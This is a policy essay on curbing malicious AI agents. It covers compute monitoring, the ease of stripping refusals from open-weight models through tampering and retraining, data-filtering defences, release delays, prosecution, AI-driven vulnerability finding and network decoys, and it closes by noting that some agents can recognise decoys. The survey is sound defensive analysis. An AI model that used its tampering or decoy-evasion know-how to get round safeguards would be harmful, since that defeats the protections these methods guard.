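Recording who customers are is different from inspecting the content of their work, but the comparison with banks is less reassuring than it sounds. American banks send the government millions of reports of suspicious activity each year, and the customers named in them usually never find out. Names and usage records can also be sensitive by themselves. They could reveal that a drug company has started a large secret project, or identify a dissident who rents a server to publish under a false name. A stolen database of customers' passports would harm people who had done nothing wrong.

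*Governing Through the Cloud* treats balancing privacy against reducing risk as a critical challenge for its own proposals. A high computing threshold makes this easier, because only a few hundred organisations might have to explain themselves. A rule meant to catch one attacker with one server has to cover nearly everyone, including millions who pose no danger. It also reduces risk less, because the attacker can move to a hijacked machine or a graphics card at home.

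### If the most dangerous agents need a lot of computing power

The case for monitoring is much stronger if small models turn out to be too weak for the worst attacks. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so running even one copy requires a server with about eight large chips. An attack might also need thousands of copies searching for unknown flaws, or very long reasoning before each step. If causing a catastrophe took 5,000 chips for several months, a group like Aum Shinrikyo would have to buy or rent them, and the seller would have a chance to notice.

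Monitoring would help less against a state, which can run its own data centres and exempt its own spies from monitoring. Limits on chip sales could still slow a foreign state. A worm that collected computing power from its victims would avoid both controls, but it would first have to succeed on weak hardware.

Even then, the advantage might not last. If the hardware needed for an attack fell 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye found for the cost of a fixed level of AI performance, a job that took 5,000 chips today would take about 385 in a year and 30 in two years. The 385 chips would fall below the threshold in the November rule, and an ordinary company could rent 30 without attracting attention.

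## What can be done about agents that run on open-weight models?

No current measure reliably stops someone from running a malicious agent on an open-weight model they have already downloaded. Before release, developers can test a model, delay it, or train it without some dangerous knowledge. After release, the most useful work is securing the systems that agents attack, where fixing flaws takes much longer than finding them.

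A provider that hosts a model can close an account or tighten a classifier overnight, but the developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with their copies, update those copies or recall them.

Refusals are also easy to remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, and every model was vulnerable to at least one. The paper scored the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing the answers were. Every model's highest score was above 0.74, even counting only versions that kept at least 90% of their score on a general test. A high score shows that a model will try to help with harm, but doesn't show that its help would work.

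Once one person has removed a model's refusals, others can download the altered copy, as BOSSAI's operator could. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that well-resourced attackers benefit most from the largest models, because running and retraining them takes so much hardware and expertise.

### Testing a model at its worst

Since attackers can alter an open-weight model, its developer needs to test how dangerous they could make it. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model was still less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" danger level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also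 reports that, on most biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The results can also look less comforting. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. The top models on that test were within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

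Comparing each new model with those already available can let danger build up through increases that each seem minor. Ten releases, each 3% more dangerous than the last, together raise the danger by 34%. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's "High" level, avoids this drift.

Tests can also go out of date, because scaffolds keep improving after a model's release. According to Guan and colleagues, earlier studies had dismissed models that fit on a single GPU as too weak for serious attacks. But the scaffold of their experimental worm gave such a model many of the technical facts it lacked, and the worm took over most of a test network. A developer who had relied on the earlier studies to release the model could not have recalled it, so developers should leave a wide margin between the test results and the limit.

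### Delaying release

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019, with the largest version last, and in July 2025 it postponed gpt-oss to run more safety tests. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a similar delay for a closed model. Anthropic can keep improving that model's safeguards after launch, but the developer of an open-weight model has to finish its safeguards before release.

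A delay helps most if defenders can use the model in the meantime to find and fix flaws. Six weeks would often be too short. Organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to a Moody's study reported in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026). A delay also achieves little if another developer publishes a comparable model first.

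### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, so removing the refusals makes that knowledge available again. Some researchers have instead tried to prevent models from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological threats from the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. A keyword search picked out suspicious documents, and in one version of the filter a small classifier then checked some of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training and did no noticeable harm to the models' other abilities.

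The models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the removed subject, using about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. But the models could still use dangerous information when a prompt contained it, and none of the defences in the study withstood retraining combined with such a prompt. This matters for agents because many can search the web for such information. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could do the same search without the model, which limits how much the model adds.

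Ten thousand steps is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone with the right data and skills could undo the filtering for less than $100. In their experiment, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that analyse proteins. This made the models worse at work on viruses, but retraining restored the lost ability for about $80 of computing time, even in the largest model.

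Filtering training data can also fail to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, appeared to have learned something about how harmful flu viruses are, even though its training data excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested a newer method that builds on filtering, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out medical text, then regularly interrupted training with a step that made the model worse at predicting it. Undoing this took 20 times as much retraining as undoing filtering alone in their largest model, which had about a billion parameters, and three times as much in their smallest. The protection may therefore become stronger in bigger models.

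Even with the twentyfold increase, however, retraining takes little compute. The largest model needed about 2.1 million tokens, which would take roughly half a minute on one H100 chip running efficiently, at six operations per parameter per token. After this retraining, the model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. It was still worse than the unfiltered model at medical questions when the experiment ended, so some of the protection lasted longer.

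These methods are better suited to biology than to hacking. Much of the knowledge an attack agent needs is ordinary programming and system administration, which honest customers want a model to have. Agents can also look up flaws that their model never learned about, as Guan and colleagues' worm did.

### Safeguards built to survive tampering

Other researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two such safeguards in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. Simple, well-known methods raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The defences added to five models in Hossain and colleagues' tests also failed.

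Hossain and colleagues also cite a review of earlier work on tampering. Inventors of defences often reported that their methods withstood thousands or even tens of thousands of steps of retraining, but the best ones lasted only several hundred when other researchers tested them. A developer who relies on a safeguard like this should have outsiders try to break it before release, because nobody can repair the published copies afterwards.

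### What open release is good for

Without a durable safeguard, the surest precaution is to keep a dangerous model closed, but this also restricts research and other beneficial uses. Most of the experiments above required researchers to train or alter a model themselves, which outsiders can't do with Claude or GPT. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) attributes the growing use of open-weight models to lower costs, data privacy and greater control. For instance, a hospital investigating a break-in can use one to analyse patients' records without sending them to another company.

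Defenders also benefit from open-weight models. When a provider's classifiers block a security researcher, the researcher can use an open-weight model without asking anyone's permission. If every strong model were closed, a few companies would decide who could use one and at what price, and a government could pressure them to cut off another country.

Restrictions in one country would not stop developers elsewhere from publishing open-weight models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who say that China's embrace of these models is narrowing its AI gap with the United States. If American developers stopped publishing models, attackers could download Chinese ones, and American researchers would depend on them too.

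Some people who follow open models closely have become less sure of their position. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes October's wave of serious software flaws as when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. But Lambert also thinks the strain on the people responding to attacks "seems like the system working".

The case for open release is strong for most models, but much weaker for a model that would let many attackers do something new and very harmful. Holding back such a model for several months would preserve many of the benefits of open release, especially if outside researchers and defenders could use the model during that time. They would still depend on the developer, who would decide who got access.

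### Removing models and attack tools

Sites that host models and code can delete harmful uploads, but they can't delete the copies people have already made. In June 2022, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on a notoriously hateful message board, but copies continued to circulate elsewhere.

Removal still makes a tool harder to find. That may put off people who are just curious, as the closure of HackForums' booter section seems to have put off some customers, but a determined operator needs only one working copy.

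Hosting sites also have to avoid removing tools that defenders need. In March 2021 the code-hosting site GitHub took down code that exploited a flaw in Microsoft's email servers while attackers were using the same flaw. Security researchers protested, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub then revised its rules to allow such code for research, but it can restrict code that supports an ongoing attack.

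A ban on every tool that weakens safeguards would cover *TamperBench*, whose code runs tampering attacks so that developers can test their defences. A better rule would focus on what a tool adds for criminals. An altered model might have an honest use, but an agent that comes with a list of victims and a way to collect ransoms does not.

### Prosecuting operators and publishers

Breaking into a computer is a crime whatever model the attacker uses, and the police don't necessarily need an AI provider's records to prove it. In the BOSSAI case, investigators found the suspected hackers through an undertaker. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave a 25-year-old man a suspended three-year sentence for creating malware with the help of chatbots. He had not used an agent, but the case shows that criminal law can deal with AI-assisted attacks. Criminal law is much less useful against operators who work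 for a foreign government.

Some laws also cover the people who supply the tools. In Britain, it is a crime to supply a hacking tool while believing that somebody is likely to use it for a computer offence, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. This law would be easy to apply to someone who advertises an attack agent to thieves, but much harder to apply to a researcher who publishes one for defenders, because any good attack tool will probably reach some criminals.

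A clearer duty could require precautions before publication, like those Guan and colleagues took with their worm. They left out features that would have helped it hide and told the Canadian government about the threat. They plan to publish the test network and are working with their university on a way for approved researchers to request the worm's code. Requiring similar steps for any agent that spreads by itself would slow some honest research, but fewer unvetted people would get the code.

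Publishers in other countries could ignore such a duty. Export controls are also limited. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can help, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Fixing a software flaw stops every attacker from exploiting it, whatever model their agent runs on. Defenders can already use the strongest closed models to look for flaws, as in Anthropic's Glasswing project, which began in April 2026. Anthropic (2026) publishes a count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain.

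| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

Maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the reported flaws. Some of the rest may not need a patch, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check. Checking is also slow. The outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the possible flaws, and Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that the company is short of people for this work.

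VulnCheck's critical review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 flaws as fixed, 15 more than in September. Anthropic added nearly 12,000 possible flaws over the same period. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that another 4,866 flaws had gone to maintainers but had not been marked as fixed.

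Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 217 are only the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw that maintainers have since patched. The larger number is the better measure of repair. Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft fixed in their own products. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Anthropic sells the models, so both have an interest in the argument. But on either count, most of the reported flaws have not been fixed.

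Poor reports make the delay worse because they take up time that maintainers could have spent on real flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still needed assessment.

AI may eventually speed up repairs too, but its patches still need careful checking. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely fixed a flaw completely without changing how the program behaved. These were hard cases, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the results may already be too pessimistic.

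A patch protects only the people who install it. In the third quarter of 2026, 71% of exploitation started within a week of a flaw's disclosure, according to Rapid7 figures in Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). An organisation that takes the median 87 days to install a patch will often do so long after exploitation has begun.

Organisations can at least start by fixing the flaws that attackers are most likely to exploit. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, Microsoft, 2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small share of flaws. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. This could change as agents make it easier to try exploiting the other flaws.

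Organisations can also limit the damage from unpatched flaws. Guan and colleagues recommend isolating parts of a network from each other, so an agent that takes over one machine can't easily reach the rest. They also suggest adapting their worm into a tool that finds and patches weaknesses. Dubber and Lazar want governments to research ways of disabling an agent that has already spread out of control.

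### Closing exposed AI servers and setting decoys

Some attackers run their agents on AI servers that strangers have left open to the internet, as Symantec's honeypot showed. Owners can prevent this by requiring a login or keeping the server on a private network. Internet providers could look for open servers and warn the owners, much as some providers seem to have cleaned up devices infected with Mirai. Maor warns that many organisations adopt open-weight models without addressing the risks, which makes securing these servers increasingly important. Doing so will raise costs for operators who don't own enough hardware to run their agents, but it won't stop the others.

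Decoys can expose an agent even if no provider is watching it. Suppose a network has ten real machines and ten convincing decoys that no employee has any reason to use. An intruder who tries three different machines at random has about a 90% chance of touching at least one decoy and setting off an alarm.

Decoys are less likely to work against agents that can recognise them, as some can. Defenders can make decoys look more like their real machines, so that an agent that avoids everything suspicious will also leave some real machines alone.
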